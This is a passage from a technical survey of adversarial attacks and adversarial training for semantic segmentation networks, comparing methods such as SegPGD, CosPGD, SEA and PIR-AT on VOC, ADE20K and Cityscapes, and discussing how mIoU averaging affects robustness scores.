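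DDC-AT lost 14 points between four and six steps, which suggests that the attack had not converged. Xu and colleagues reported that increasing the count to 10 or 20 steps changed the averages by no more than 2.5 points. But when Gu and colleagues attacked the released PSPNet, its mIoU fell from 28.5% after 10 PGD steps to 19.0% after 20, 14.3% after 40 and 10.5% after 100. Their attack started from a random point instead of the clean image, which could explain some of the disagreement.

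### Why an attack built for one label is weak against many pixels

PGD attacks a classifier by raising the loss on a single label, and it succeeds once the predicted label is wrong. The usual version for segmentation networks raises the sum of the losses at all pixels. That sum can keep rising without any increase in the number of wrong pixels, because the loss at a pixel that is already wrong can always get larger.

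One colour value also affects the predictions at many pixels. The loss gradient for that value is the sum of the contributions from those pixels, and PGD uses only the sign of the sum. Suppose that raising the value would help flip a pixel that is still correct, while lowering it would increase the loss at a pixel that is already wrong. PGD then moves the value in the direction of the larger contribution.

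Croce and colleagues showed that with the standard loss, cross-entropy, the larger contribution tends to come from the wrong pixel. Let u be the logits at one pixel, p the predicted probabilities, and y the correct class out of K. Cross-entropy is −log p_y. Its gradient is p_y − 1 for the logit of the correct class and p_k for that of each wrong class k, so its squared length is

‖∇L‖² = (1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k², summed over the wrong classes

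The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y. Their squares have the smallest sum when all K − 1 of them are equal, which gives (1 − p_y)²/(K − 1). No probability exceeds 1, so each square is at most the probability itself, and the squares add up to at most 1 − p_y. Therefore

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)² ≤ ‖∇L‖² ≤ (1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y)

Both bounds grow as p_y falls, that is, as the pixel becomes more wrong.

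VOC has 21 classes. If a pixel's correct class has probability 0.01, the pixel is misclassified, and the squared length of its loss gradient with respect to the logits is at least 21/20 × 0.99² = 1.03, so the length is at least 1.01. If the correct class has probability 0.9, the squared length is at most 0.1² + 0.1 = 0.11, so the length is at most 0.33. The misclassified pixel's gradient is therefore at least three times as long as the correctly classified pixel's.

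The true ratio is larger, at least seven, because the squares of the wrong-class probabilities add up to at most (1 − p_y)², which lowers the upper limit for the correct pixel to 0.14. These lengths measure the gradient with respect to the logits. The gradient with respect to the image also depends on how strongly the logits at each pixel respond to the colour values.

### SegPGD and SegPGD-AT

Gu and colleagues dealt with this by weighting correct and wrong pixels differently. Their attack, SegPGD, raises

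L = (1 − λ) · (loss of correct pixels) + λ · (loss of wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

at step t of T. In a 100-step attack, the first step counts only the correct pixels. Halfway through, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and at the end they are almost equal. DAG, which counts only correct pixels throughout, corresponds to λ = 0 and lets flipped pixels drift back. Gu and colleagues found a similar problem with a small fixed λ.

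The schedule corrects the imbalance for only part of the attack. After about a quarter of the steps in the example above, the pixel at 0.01 again pulls harder than the one at 0.9, because the weights no longer offset the sevenfold difference in pull.

SegPGD-AT is adversarial training with SegPGD as the attack. Like the method of Xu and colleagues, it uses batches in which half the images are clean, but it needs no extra branches. The table gives the mIoU, in per cent, of PSPNets on VOC at 8/255.

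| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | SegPGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 75.9 | 28.5 | 10.5 | – |
| PGD, 3 steps | 74.5 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.4 | 26.6 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 75.0 | 21.8 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.5 | 25.7 | 19.2 | 17.0 |

Of the five methods, DDC-AT scores best after 10 PGD steps and worst after 100. A comparison that stopped at 10 steps would have gotten most of their ranking wrong.

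The choice of training attack made little difference. With seven training steps, SegPGD training beat PGD training by 2.3 points under PGD attack and by 0.8 under SegPGD attack. Going from three training steps to seven helped more, adding 6.7 points for SegPGD training under SegPGD attack.

The 17.0% in the last row is probably too high. Croce and colleagues could not obtain the network, and they point out that 100 steps of SegPGD are a much weaker test than their own.

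### CosPGD

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, objected to the hard switch in SegPGD. A pixel's weight jumps whenever its predicted class changes between right and wrong, even if the probabilities have barely moved, so the direction of the attack can swing back and forth. Their attack multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by a smooth weight instead:

weight = p_y / ‖p‖₂

This weight is the cosine of the angle between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The pixel at 0.9 gets a weight of at least 0.99. The pixel at 0.01 gets between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on how its remaining probability is spread over the other classes. A flipped pixel keeps a small weight, which grows if the pixel starts to drift back toward the correct class, so no schedule is needed.

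Agnihotri and colleagues tracked the gradients over 100 attack steps on a VOC network. The change in gradient between steps grew during SegPGD and stayed constant during CosPGD, whose gradients also switched direction less often. On an ordinary DeepLabv3 at 8/255, 100 steps of PGD reduced mIoU to 6.8%, SegPGD to 2.7%, and CosPGD to almost zero.

In one of their pictures, PGD and SegPGD make the network label nearly the whole image as a class that is present somewhere in it. The region that belongs to this class is therefore still labeled correctly, which is where the last few points come from. Neither attack goes on to change that region's label, whereas CosPGD makes the network assign it a third class.

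Weak attacks can also produce the wrong robustness ranking. PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabv3 after three steps of SegPGD, but less robust from five steps onwards. With CosPGD, DeepLabv3 looked more robust from the start.

Croce and colleagues, by contrast, found CosPGD weaker than SegPGD on every VOC network they tested. They had no released code for either attack, so they wrote their own versions. They describe CosPGD as converting the logits with a sigmoid function, whereas the original uses softmax, and this may explain the different result.

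### Two losses that reduce the pull of wrong pixels

Croce and colleagues replaced cross-entropy itself. Their first alternative is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the prediction p and the correct answer e_y with their average m:

L_JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(e_y ‖ m), with m = (p + e_y)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Cross-entropy can grow without limit, but L_JS never exceeds log 2. Its gradient for the logit of class k is

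½ · p_y · log( p_y / (1 + p_y) ) · (δ_yk − p_k)

where δ_yk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The last bracket is the cross-entropy gradient with its sign reversed, and the negative logarithm reverses it back. So L_JS pulls in the same direction as cross-entropy, multiplied by a factor that goes to zero as p_y does. The factor is about 0.02 for the pixel at 0.01 and 0.34 for the one at 0.9. The correct pixel now pulls slightly harder than the wrong one, and in some cases twice as hard. The strongest pull comes from pixels with p_y around one third, many of which are close to changing class.

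This property is useful for an attack on many pixels, because pixels that the model already gets confidently wrong need no more work. It would be bad for training a classifier, since the most confident mistakes would produce almost no correction.

The second alternative, masked cross-entropy, excludes misclassified pixels from the gradient, as DAG does, so they can again drift back to the correct class. Croce and colleagues suggest that this risk depends on the perturbation budget. With a large budget, the attack pushes misclassified pixels far past the decision boundary, and they seldom return. With a small budget, many pixels stay near the boundary, and the attack has to keep them misclassified.

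Their results fit this explanation. On a partly robust VOC network, Jensen-Shannon was the better attack at 4/255, leaving 88.7% pixel accuracy, compared with 89.2% for masking. At 12/255, masking was clearly better, leaving 31.5%, compared with 38.6% for Jensen-Shannon.

### An attack aimed at mIoU

Both losses treat every pixel alike, which suits an attack on pixel accuracy. But mIoU gives a class that covers few pixels as much weight as one that covers many. An attacker cannot optimise mIoU directly one image at a time, because the standard score adds up each class's intersection and union pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing one by the other.

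Croce and colleagues found a limit on mIoU that does split into separate images. For a class s, let TP_s, FP_s and FN_s be its true positives, false positives and false negatives, and let N_s = TP_s + FN_s be the number of pixels that really belong to it. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger:

IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s) ≤ TP_s / N_s

The right-hand side is the share of the class's pixels that the network gets right. Averaging over the classes gives

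mIoU ≤ (1/K) · Σ TP_s / N_s

The true positives of a class are summed over all images, so each correct pixel of class s contributes 1/(K · N_s) regardless of the other images. The attack therefore divides the masked cross-entropy at each pixel by N_y, the size of that pixel's true class. It takes the class sizes from the training images to avoid using information about the test set.

In a set with 90 background pixels and 10 bird pixels, a correct bird pixel counts nine times as much as a correct background pixel. For an attack on pixel accuracy, flipping either one does the same damage.

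At 12/255, the balanced loss reduced the partly robust network's mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the unbalanced loss, but it left more pixels correct (36.9% compared with 31.5%).

### Starting with a larger budget

The search for a perturbation can also stall, whichever loss it uses. Croce and colleagues noticed that the same attacks reduced accuracy to zero when the budget was large enough, so the gradients were still useful. They therefore start with a larger budget and reduce it in stages. Of 300 steps, the first 90 use twice the intended budget, the next 90 use one and a half times, and the last 120 use the budget itself. For a test at 12/255, the limits are 24/255, 18/255 and 12/255. At each change, they clip the perturbation to the new limit and continue.

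The attack uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With 300 steps in total, shrinking the budget led to lower accuracy in almost every case than keeping it constant or making three fresh starts of 100 steps each. The difference was largest at 12/255.

### SEA

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs APGD three times on each image with the shrinking budget, once each with the Jensen-Shannon, masked and balanced losses. Each run takes 300 steps, for a total of 900 per image. Raising each run to 500 steps lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points, and repeating the whole test with different random starts changed them by a few tenths of a point.

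For pixel accuracy, SEA combines the three runs by keeping the perturbation that leaves the fewest correct pixels in each image. For mIoU, however, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others. With three candidates for each of 1,449 validation images, there are 3¹⁴⁴⁹ combinations, which is too many to try.

SEA uses a greedy search instead:

1. Find the single loss that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole set, and use its perturbation for every image.
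2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another perturbation if that lowers the mIoU of the whole set.
3. Repeat the second step until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes five to ten rounds.

The search needs only the pixel counts for each image and perturbation, so it takes almost no time compared with the attacks. It may stop at a combination that no single switch can make worse, even though a worse combination exists. The accuracy and mIoU that SEA reports for a network usually come from different selections of perturbations.

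### Results on VOC

Croce and colleagues tested the released DDC-AT network and a network of their own, which has a newer design and a backbone initialised from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. Each attack ran for 300 steps. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in per cent.

| Attack | DDC-AT, 2/255 | DDC-AT, 8/255 | Partly robust, 4/255 | Partly robust, 8/255 | Partly robust, 12/255 |
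|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 7.1 / 3.9 | 4.5 / 3.2 | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 3.9 / 2.2 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.2 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| Masked | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Balanced | 2.1 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
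| SEA | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

DDC-AT fell to 0.2% pixel accuracy at 2/255, a quarter of the budget it had trained with. The new losses were not essential to this drop, since SegPGD with 300 well-chosen steps had already reduced its accuracy to 3.9%. The original paper reported 33.8% mIoU mostly because its attack stopped after six steps.

On the partly robust network, the choice of attack makes little difference at 4/255 but a large one at 12/255, where SegPGD leaves 45.3% of pixels correct and SEA leaves 28.1%. Measured by mIoU, the network would have seemed almost three times as robust under SegPGD as under SEA.

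ALMA prox, an attack from the 2022 paper on proximal splitting, did worse still. It searches for the smallest perturbation that mislabels 99% of an image's pixels. Croce and colleagues ran it on 160 VOC images. It did about as well as their own attacks on an ordinary network, but on a robust one it failed on 77% of the images even with changes as large as 32/255, while the masked attack succeeded on all of them.

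### Half-clean batches and hidden gradients

DDC-AT shows signs of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't help an attacker find the adversarial examples that exist near an input.

Gu and colleagues computed perturbations on an adversarially trained PSPNet with 100 steps of SegPGD and applied them to a DeepLabv3 trained with DDC-AT, which reduced its mIoU to 11.9%. Attacking the DeepLabv3 directly with 100 steps of PGD reduced it to 11.0%. Direct access to a network's gradients normally gives an attacker a much larger advantage than this 0.9-point difference. In the original DDC-AT paper, the same design had 46.0% mIoU under transferred perturbations, but those were computed with only six steps.

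*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* found a second sign, using Cityscapes rather than VOC. Its strongest attack combines the usual loss at the output with a second goal of making the backbone's features resemble a random vector. DDC-AT's mIoU was 14.3% after 120 steps of PGD and 0.5% after 120 steps of this attack.

The paper links the problem to half-clean batches. It compares two PSPNets trained with three-step PGD, one on half-adversarial batches and the other on adversarial images only:

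| Training batches | Clean | PGD, 120 steps | Attack on features and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half adversarial | 69.0 | 14.7 | 0.7 |
| All adversarial | 42.5 | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The half-adversarial network looks better under PGD but collapses under the other attack. The clean half of each batch probably lets the network keep a high clean score by making PGD fail, without becoming robust. The paper offers this only as a hypothesis, based on very few networks. If it is right, SegPGD-AT may have the same weakness, since it also used half-clean batches.

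SEA can also be misled by masked gradients, since all three of its attacks are white-box and follow the gradient. AutoAttack, the standard test for classifiers, includes a black-box attack that needs no gradients, to catch networks that mask them. Croce and colleagues left such an attack for segmentation to future work and warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of a network with masked gradients. They add that adversarial training does not usually cause masking. DDC-AT looks like an exception, although SEA still defeated it.

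They did run a partial check for masking on ADE20K, a set of photographs with 150 classes of objects and scenery. At 12/255, perturbations transferred from a less robust network left one of their models with 57.4% pixel accuracy, while SEA, a white-box attack, left it with 8.9%. This large gap is evidence against masking but not proof, since the transferred attack may have been weak.

### TsallisPGD

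SegPGD, CosPGD and the Jensen-Shannon loss each fix, in advance, how much a pixel counts at a given level of confidence. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, turned this into an adjustable setting, q:

L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the factor becomes 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0 the factor is p_y itself, so in the running example the pixel at 0.9 pulls at least six times as hard as the one at 0.01. The lower bound on the gradient is largest at

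p_y = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

which is 0.75 for q = −2, 0.5 for q = 0, and 0 for q = 1. A low q therefore concentrates the attack on pixels that the network gets right with confidence.

No single value of q was best everywhere. On the partly robust VOC network, q = 0.5 gave the lowest accuracy at a budget of 4/255, q = 0 at 8/255 and q = −1 at 12/255. Matyasko and colleagues therefore raise q steadily during the attack. They tried six schedules on held-out images, chose the one that raises q from −2 to 1, and used it unchanged in all later tests. Across 21 combinations of network and budget on three datasets, the attack with this schedule had the best average rank of the six single attacks they compared.

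It does not beat SEA on VOC. The table compares them on the partly robust network, again with pixel accuracy and then mIoU.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD, one run | 88.7 / 64.7 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 30.7 / 9.7 |
| Several fixed values of q, combined | 88.6 / 64.4 | 71.2 / 36.3 | 27.2 / 7.3 |
| SEA, three runs | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

At 12/255, one run of TsallisPGD leaves the model with 2.6 points more accuracy and 4.2 points more mIoU than SEA does, but uses a third of the computation. Combining runs with different fixed values of q, using SEA's selection method, leaves 0.9 points less accuracy than SEA but 1.8 points more mIoU. The mIoU gap is unsurprising, because none of the Tsallis attacks weights pixels by class, and the comparison left out the balanced loss, SEA's best single attack on mIoU. Adding a Tsallis run to SEA might be more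 useful than replacing SEA with it.

Matyasko and colleagues also gave every older attack APGD steps and a shrinking budget. With these changes, SegPGD left 35.9% accuracy at 12/255, down from the 45.3% that Croce and colleagues had measured. More than half of the gap between SegPGD and SEA therefore came from SegPGD's search method rather than its loss. CosPGD left 34.6% accuracy, which made it slightly stronger than SegPGD by that measure, but it was slightly weaker by mIoU.

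In the same experiments, DDC-AT did make PSPNet more robust, but at budgets too small to be of much use. At 0.5/255, TsallisPGD reduced an ordinary PSPNet to 4.3% accuracy and the DDC-AT one to 28.1%. At 1/255, the figures were 0.1% and 2.3%. DDC-AT seems to have nearly doubled the budget an attacker needs. The comparison is not exact, because the ordinary network had a much higher clean mIoU, 85.9% against 76.9%, and must have been trained differently.

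### SegTrans

*SegTrans* proposes a way to make perturbations computed on one segmentation network transfer better to others. Segmentation networks rely on context, so a person above a pair of wheels makes the wheels easier to recognise as a bicycle. If a perturbation damages one object, the target network may still recognise it from the rest of the scene. Different designs also rely on different parts of an image, so a perturbation may work only on the network it was computed on.

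The attack divides the image into a grid of 16 cells, keeps one randomly placed 32-pixel square in each cell, and blacks out everything else. It needs no more than ten steps, and at each step it makes five such versions and adds up their gradients, which forces the perturbation to work on fragments with little context.

On VOC at 8/255, perturbations computed on an FCN reduced an ordinary DeepLabv3+ from 75.6% mIoU to 13.0%. The paper calls this 62.6-point drop in mIoU an "attack success rate", though it is not a share of images. Under the same conditions, PGD reduced the model to 37.7%, CosPGD to 36.5% and SegPGD to 34.3%. Reweighting the pixels, as CosPGD and SegPGD do, helped very little here, although it makes a large difference when the attacker has the target model's gradients.

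SegTrans's lead over PGD probably comes partly from a larger perturbation. All the attacks had the same limit, but the published signal-to-noise ratios imply a typical change of about 7.5 steps out of 255 for SegTrans and only 3.3 for PGD. An attack that adds momentum to FGSM left 24.5% mIoU with a typical change of 6.3. However, EBAD, which combines several substitute networks, left 25.7% with changes no larger than PGD's, so size is not the whole explanation.

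A transfer attack this strong could provide some of the gradient-free testing that SEA lacks, but so far the evidence comes mostly from ordinary networks. *SegTrans* does test versions of DeepLabv3+ adversarially trained against FGSM and SegPGD, and reports that their mIoU under attack stayed below 40%. It does not test DDC-AT or the partly robust networks of Croce and colleagues.

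## Segmentation models that stay partly robust, and what their average scores hide

Croce and colleagues tested their attacks on a partly robust network trained with their own method, PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Adversarial Training). Of the VOC segmentation networks that outside researchers have been able to attack, only the PIR-AT models have kept much of their mIoU at 8/255. Halmosi and colleagues later argued that even these scores overstate the models' robustness, because the usual way of averaging mIoU gives small objects very little weight.

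Most of this evidence is about the task and the metric. A comparison with ADE20K also gives evidence about image content, because the task, metric and image size are nearly the same.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers usually build a segmentation network from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and a randomly initialized decoder that turns the backbone's features into a label for each pixel. Such a backbone normally has no resistance to attack. The ordinary ConvNeXt-T (a recent convolutional design) that Croce and colleagues used scored 80.9% on clean ImageNet images and 0.0% under attack at 4/255.

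PIR-AT starts from an adversarially trained version of the same classifier, which scored 72.7% on clean images and 49.5% under attack. The rest of the method is standard adversarial training with PGD at 4/255, usually with five steps per image. Unlike DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT, it trains only on adversarial images. Croce and colleagues also tried training against the new losses from their attacks, but this did not improve on cross-entropy.

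They trained on 8,498 VOC images for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and tested on all 1,449 validation images with SEA, their ensemble of three attacks. Each cell in the table gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in per cent.

| Budget | VOC: PSPNet, ResNet-50 | VOC: UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | VOC: UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S | ADE20K: UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | ADE20K: Segmenter, ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
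| Clean | 90.6 / 68.9 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 93.1 / 76.6 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 69.1 / 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 81.5 / 47.7 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 89.1 / 66.0 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 55.3 / 14.9 |
| 8/255 | 50.6 / 11.2 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 71.0 / 36.4 | 26.4 / 4.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 12.9 / 1.4 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 27.6 / 6.2 | 3.1 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

On VOC, the UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone kept 86% of its clean mIoU at the attack budget used in training, 46% at twice that budget and 7% at three times. The same network with ordinary training had a clean mIoU of 77.2%, only two points higher, and fell to 0.6% at 1/255.

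PIR-AT's PSPNet is a fairer comparison with DDC-AT, which used the same design and fell to zero. It kept 47.7% mIoU at 4/255, so the newer architecture does not account for all of the improvement. The architecture does account for a lot, since UPerNet scored three times as high as PSPNet at 8/255. Some of that gap existed before segmentation training, as the robust ResNet-50 classified only 35.0% of ImageNet images correctly under attack, compared with 49.5% for ConvNeXt-T.

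Later tests have not changed these figures much. The combined attacks of Matyasko and colleagues lowered the VOC network's accuracy by another half point at 8/255, and the ADE20K Segmenter's from 33.3% to 32.9%. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and detection models, lists a much higher mIoU of 43.7% for the VOC network, but used only ten iterations of a CosPGD variant. It concludes that training can make segmentation more reliable to some extent, but that a significant gap remains.

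### What the robust backbone contributes

Croce and colleagues varied the type of starting backbone, the number of PGD steps and the number of epochs on VOC to separate the effect of the backbone from that of longer or harder training. All the networks in the next table are UPerNets with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. Each heading gives these three settings in that order, and the cells again give accuracy, then mIoU.

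| Budget | Ordinary, 2 steps, 50 epochs | Robust, 2 steps, 50 epochs | Ordinary, 2 steps, 300 epochs | Ordinary, 5 steps, 50 epochs | Robust, 5 steps, 50 epochs | Ordinary, 5 steps, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.4 / 77.4 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 92.8 / 75.5 |
| 4/255 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 88.6 / 64.8 |
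| 8/255 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 50.2 / 21.0 | 44.1 / 16.6 | 65.3 / 28.2 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 71.5 / 35.1 |
| 12/255 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.3 / 2.4 | 4.6 / 0.1 | 22.0 / 4.7 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 23.7 / 5.1 |

With two PGD steps and 50 epochs, changing the backbone raised pixel accuracy at 4/255 from 2.6% to 86.7%. The network that scored 2.6% had the highest clean score of the six, so its performance on clean images would not have revealed the failure.

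According to Croce and colleagues, the same two-step, 50-epoch recipe is enough to make a robust classifier on ImageNet, and they take its failure on VOC as a sign that adversarial training is harder for segmentation. Dataset size may be part of the reason, since 50 epochs present the network with about 64 million images on ImageNet but only 425,000 on this VOC training set.

Results from longer training support that explanation. An ordinary backbone reached 86.5% after 300 epochs with two steps. With five steps, it matched PIR-AT almost exactly at 4/255 and 8/255, though PIR-AT kept a noticeable lead in accuracy at 12/255, 28.1% against 23.7%. So on VOC, a robust backbone mainly saves training time and does little to raise the best achievable score.

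The sixfold saving counts only the segmentation training. Croce and colleagues downloaded backbones that had already been trained on ImageNet. For ConvNeXt-T, that training took 300 epochs on 1.28 million images, about 900 times as many image presentations as the 50 epochs on VOC, though with smaller images.

The number of PGD steps used in training mattered most at large perturbation budgets. With a robust backbone, going from two steps to five added 1.9 points of accuracy at 4/255 and 21.5 points at 8/255. Testing only at 4/255 would have made two-step training look almost as good as five-step training.

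### ADE20K

ADE20K has 20,210 training and 2,000 validation images. Croce and colleagues cropped them to 512×512 pixels, close to the 473×473 they used for VOC, and used the same UPerNet backbone for both datasets. At 8/255, the VOC network kept 46% of its clean mIoU and the ADE20K network kept 15%. PIR-AT also reduced clean mIoU far more on ADE20K, from 41.1% with ordinary training to 31.7%, a loss of nine points compared with two on VOC.

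Image size can't explain the difference. ADE20K's 150 classes include "stuff" such as wall, floor and sky as well as countable things. If an attack makes a network confuse the floor with the wall, its ADE20K score goes down, but on VOC both are background, so the prediction is still correct.

Starting from a robust backbone helped here too. With two-step training for 128 epochs, accuracy at 4/255 was 0.4% when starting from an ordinary backbone and 45.9% when starting from a robust one. With five-step training, 32 epochs from a robust backbone gave higher robust scores than 128 epochs from an ordinary one, though the shorter run's clean mIoU was about a point lower.

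### Ten attacks on 22 networks

Halmosi and colleagues suspected that published evaluations were still too weak, because robust classifiers normally lose clean accuracy and the robust segmentation networks seemed to lose almost none. They collected or trained 22 adversarially trained networks for VOC and Cityscapes, including two PIR-AT models, which they call SEA-AT. They ran ten attacks on each network at 8/255.

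Four attacks came from an early version of SEA. Four others search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds: ALMA prox, the related method PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes. These have no fixed budget, so the researchers clipped their results to 8/255. The remaining two, which were new, replace PGD's fixed steps with those of Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train networks. One of them lowers the cosine similarity between the logits and the correct labels instead of raising the cross-entropy.

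For each image, Halmosi and colleagues kept whichever of the ten perturbations did the most damage. This was useful because no attack was best everywhere. The new cosine attack was often the strongest against ordinary networks, while the SEA attacks worked better on the PIR-AT models.

The table gives percentage scores on VOC before and after the combined attack. The first six networks are PSPNets and the last two are UPerNets. The "object pixels" column leaves out pixels whose true label is background.

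| Training | Pixel accuracy | Accuracy on object pixels | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 → 0.0 | 87.6 → 0.0 | 68.9 → 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 91.4 → 0.0 | 87.0 → 0.0 | 67.5 → 0.0 |
| PGD, half adversarial | 91.2 → 0.5 | 86.7 → 0.0 | 66.7 → 0.1 |
| SegPGD, half adversarial | 88.2 → 0.2 | 67.3 → 0.0 | 51.6 → 0.0 |
| PGD, all adversarial | 79.3 → 39.3 | 40.6 → 8.2 | 24.3 → 5.4 |
| SegPGD, all adversarial | 79.1 → 46.2 | 38.5 → 9.1 | 23.3 → 5.9 |
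| PIR-AT, ConvNeXt-T | 92.8 → 71.8 | 86.4 → 53.0 | 72.1 → 32.8 |
| PIR-AT, ConvNeXt-S | 93.1 → 70.6 | 88.5 → 55.5 | 73.5 → 32.7 |

Under attack, the scores of every network trained on batches of half clean images fell to almost zero, on both Cityscapes and VOC. DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT networks withstand perturbations of up to about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for ordinary networks. Both limits are smaller than one step in an 8-bit image, so the difference has no practical value.

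The SegPGD-AT result is the first strong test of that method. Halmosi and colleagues did not have the original weights, so they trained their own copies with the published code. The copies are imperfect, with a clean mIoU of 51.6% on VOC, compared with 74.5% in the original paper under a more favourable evaluation. Still, all four half-adversarial copies, covering two designs and two datasets, fell below 0.1% mIoU under attack.

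Training on adversarial images alone gave some real robustness but greatly reduced performance on clean images. The PSPNet trained with PGD scored 12 points lower in clean accuracy than its half-adversarial counterpart, and its clean mIoU fell from 66.7% to 24.3%. It recognised only two in five object pixels on unaltered photographs.

PIR-AT also trains on fully adversarial batches, yet its PSPNet had a clean mIoU of 68.9%, so such batches are not always this harmful. But PIR-AT trains at 4/255 instead of 8/255, takes five steps instead of three, and starts from a robust backbone. No experiment shows which of these differences kept the clean score higher.

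The fully adversarially trained networks did better on Cityscapes. Under attack, the SegPGD-trained PSPNet kept 65% of its clean mIoU there, compared with 25% on VOC, even though the Cityscapes images had more pixels. Street scenes resemble one another and contain large regions of road and sky, so they may be easier to defend than the varied objects in VOC.

The ten attacks mostly confirmed the earlier result for the PIR-AT models. The ConvNeXt-T network had 71.8% accuracy and 32.8% mIoU, close to the 71.7% and 34.6% it had under SEA alone. Halmosi and colleagues base their case against these models on a different way of calculating mIoU.

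### Two ways of averaging mIoU

With C classes and N images, and with TP, FP and FN counted for class c in image n, the standard pooled score is

mIoU by class = (1/C) · Σ_c [ Σ_n TP / Σ_n (TP + FP + FN) ]

The alternative is to calculate a separate IoU for every class in every image, and then average:

mIoU by image = (1/(N·C)) · Σ_n Σ_c [ TP / (TP + FP + FN) ]

Suppose an attacker perturbs two photographs of birds. In one, the bird covers 10,000 pixels and the network still labels all of them correctly. In the other, the bird covers 100 pixels and the network misses all of them. Pooling the pixels from both images gives an IoU for birds of 10,000/10,100, or 99%, even though the network missed one of the two birds. Averaging the two images' IoUs gives (100% + 0%)/2, or 50%.

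Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, had already criticised the pooled score for favouring large objects, though they did not consider attacks. The VOC organisers adopted the pooled score in 2008 because their earlier measure, average accuracy per class, did not penalise false positives. Wang and colleagues point out that people judge segmentations one picture at a time, and they recommend reporting image-level scores alongside the pooled score.

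The PIR-AT models look far weaker when scored by image. Under the ten attacks, the ConvNeXt-T network's mIoU fell from 74.1% to 13.2%, and the ConvNeXt-S network's fell from 75.1% to 12.9%. Halmosi and colleagues concluded that the models protect large objects at the expense of small ones, a pattern they call size bias. In their examples, the attacks completely removed small birds from the predicted labels but left most of a large one.

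They also point to the gap between the per-class and per-image averages. Under attack, the PIR-AT network scored higher by class (32.8%) than by image (13.2%). The fully adversarial PSPNets scored lower by class than by image. The one trained with SegPGD, for example, scored 5.9% by class and 13.3% by image.

### The background class

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set. A program that always labels every pixel as background has a pixel accuracy of 74%, and no attack can lower it. This accuracy is higher than that of either PIR-AT model under the ten attacks, and only five points below the clean accuracy of the fully adversarial PSPNets.

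Such a program finds no objects, and its pooled mIoU is 0.74/21, or 3.5%. The attacked PSPNets score barely higher, at 5.4% and 5.9%. The PIR-AT models score far higher and still label more than half of the object pixels correctly.

Leaving out background pixels raises the ConvNeXt-T network's pooled mIoU under attack from 32.8% to 43.1%, even though background is the easiest class. The score rises because it no longer counts objects that the network wrongly predicts in the background. Judging from the two accuracy figures, roughly a fifth of the background pixels get an object label at 8/255, so the attacks add false objects as well as removing real ones.

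Croce and colleagues train with background as a class. To check whether this hurt ordinary training, they compared versions with and without the background class on ADE20K (151 and 150 classes). Both had 43.8% mIoU on the 150 named classes.

### Stray pixels in the image-wise score

Averaging by image also has a problem, because most VOC photographs contain one or two of the twenty object classes and the formula doesn't specify how to score the others. If a class appears in neither the true labels nor the prediction, its IoU is 0/0, and the obvious solution is to leave it out of the average. If the network wrongly assigns even a few pixels to an absent class, that class's IoU is 0.

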